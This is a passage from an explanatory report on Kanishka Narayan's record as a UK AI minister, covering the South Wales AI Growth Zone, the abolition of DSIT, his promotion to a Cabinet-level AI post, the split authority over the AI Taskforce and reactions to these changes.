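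The same day, Spencer asked him to confirm that Parliament would have some way to scrutinise directions issued under the bill, even those the government had redacted for national security reasons. Narayan answered "Yes". Spencer returned to the answer in a point of order on 24 February, after MPs had received a letter (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026)). Answering such a question with one word was risky because MPs hold ministers to assurances they give in committee.

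### The South Wales AI Growth Zone

The South Wales zone runs along the M4 motorway from Newport to Bridgend. Its site in the Vale is the Bro Tathan business park. Swansea Bay News reported that the government expected more than 5,000 jobs across the whole zone over ten years. Narayan had campaigned as a backbencher for a zone in his constituency, which raises the question of whether he used his new job to get one.

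There is little record of his part in AI Growth Zones. On 13 November he made a written statement on the national programme, DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), which put the potential private investment at up to £100 billion. In a written answer about AI in Wales on 9 December, he said that two of the four zones announced by then were Welsh (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence and Semiconductors* (2025)). He also co-chaired a meeting of the AI Energy Council that discussed faster grid connections and cheaper electricity for data centres in the zones (Business News Wales' *AI Energy Council Discusses Energy Infrastructure to Support AI Growth Zones*).

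None of these records shows who chose the sites, or whether Narayan took part in the choice or stood aside from it. The Vale might have been included even without his involvement. The government had promised Wales a zone before he became a minister, and Peters, in *Wales named as future home of AI Growth Zone*, reported that Bridgend, next door to the Vale, was the likely place for a large data centre campus. An American company, Vantage Data Centers, was behind both the Bridgend and Bro Tathan projects, and had recently won planning consent at Bro Tathan when Barry (2025) reported on the zone for the Western Mail. A zone built around Vantage's plans would probably have included both sites.

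### Promotion and the end of DSIT

In April 2026 Narayan told the Foreign Affairs Committee that reorganising Whitehall was "rarely the answer to a problem". On 20 July Andy Burnham abolished DSIT in a reorganisation of Whitehall. He promoted Narayan, while Kendall lost her job. Burnham moved much of DSIT's work to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), under Jonathan Reynolds. The culture department took over online safety and digital government.

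Narayan became Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, based jointly in BIST and the Cabinet Office. According to *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, his work at BIST covers AI policy, AI Growth Zones, data infrastructure, semiconductors, robotics, AI for science, support for British AI companies, and AI use across the economy. At the Cabinet Office, he is responsible for the national AI strategy, the AI Security Institute, a new AI Taskforce, an AI Economics Institute shared with the Treasury, and AI use in the public sector.

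Public sector AI was an important gain, since it had been Murray's responsibility. His job is otherwise narrower. He no longer covers online safety, and the list of his duties no longer includes the Intellectual Property Office. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister* reported renewed calls for stronger representation of intellectual property in government. Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty (2026) reported in *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* that some people had thought his old remit too wide.

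The AI Taskforce divides authority in an unusual way. The government's press release of 24 July, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, names Narayan as its leader and Patrick Vallance, a former Chief Scientific Adviser and science minister, as its chair. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to the most senior civil servant, Cabinet Secretary Antonia Romeo, but Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. Its staff work alongside Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, in the new office that supports Burnham and the Cabinet.

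Narayan therefore shares oversight of the Taskforce with Romeo, while its chair can bypass Narayan and go directly to Burnham. This may work well if Narayan and Vallance agree, because Vallance brings scientific standing and Narayan can argue for their plans in Cabinet. The press release does not specify who decides if they disagree about priorities. Dods Political Intelligence warned that the arrangement could create competing centres of influence unless the government made clear who controlled the budget, the officials and the final decisions.

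### Was he the first AI minister?

Narayan was not the first minister with AI in his title, although several reports of his promotion called him Britain's first AI minister, including the University of Salford's *Andy Burnham appoints UK's first dedicated AI Minister* (2026). *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Online Safety*, a list of office holders, records that Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, was minister for artificial intelligence and intellectual property from March 2023 to July 2024. Clark followed him as minister for AI and digital government. Narayan had already held the AI brief for ten months before the promotion, so a local station used the headline *Kanishka Narayan retains AI minister role as Burnham signals early priorities*.

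Camrose, Clark and Narayan in his first post all held the lowest ministerial rank, and each had a title that covered another subject besides AI. Narayan is the first to hold a more senior post devoted to AI alone, and the first AI minister invited to attend Cabinet.

AI had already been represented in Cabinet, although Narayan said in the press release on the Taskforce that its importance was why it was "now at the UK Cabinet's table". Kyle and Kendall had both been full members of Cabinet who led their own department and were responsible for AI among other things. Narayan can concentrate on AI, but he is less senior than they were.

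### Reactions to the change

Much of the technology industry welcomed his promotion. Clifford said that Narayan had brought "great energy and clarity" to the job over the previous year. Clifford's praise carries some weight because he knew the policy well, but Narayan had spent that year carrying out Clifford's own plan. Stanciuc also quotes Ringer's compliment about "day one", but it dates from September 2025 and so was not an assessment of Narayan's time in office.

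According to Dods Political Intelligence, the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies Whitehall, warned that the government could lose focus, expertise and coordination by abolishing DSIT, since AI policy would now sit apart from digital government and other new technologies. Reorganisations also reduce productivity while staff and budgets move. Tom Skinner, a former special adviser, thought Narayan might end up as a "first mate" below a Secretary of State instead of a captain. One industry figure said his promotion had helped to prevent a wider "revolt" over the changes.

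The welcome for Narayan is compatible with the warning about how government is organised. For example, he is now responsible for getting departments to use AI, but the digital government staff are in the culture department and each department decides how to run its own services. He will need to persuade ministers who outrank him, and attending Cabinet should help with that.

### Work since July 2026

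Narayan's best-documented intervention since then came on 12 October 2026, when he warned that AI posed a growing risk to Britain's cyber defences and that autonomous AI systems could have serious consequences. He also announced new measures, including a National Cyber Action Plan, according to Rediff's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Issues Stark Warning On Cyber Risks* (2026). His message was more urgent than in February, when he returned from New Delhi praising the turn towards everyday harms. It is too early to judge what the plan will achieve.

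He was still in post on 3 December 2026, when webindia123's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan says childhood in India helped him understand* described him as the UK's AI minister.
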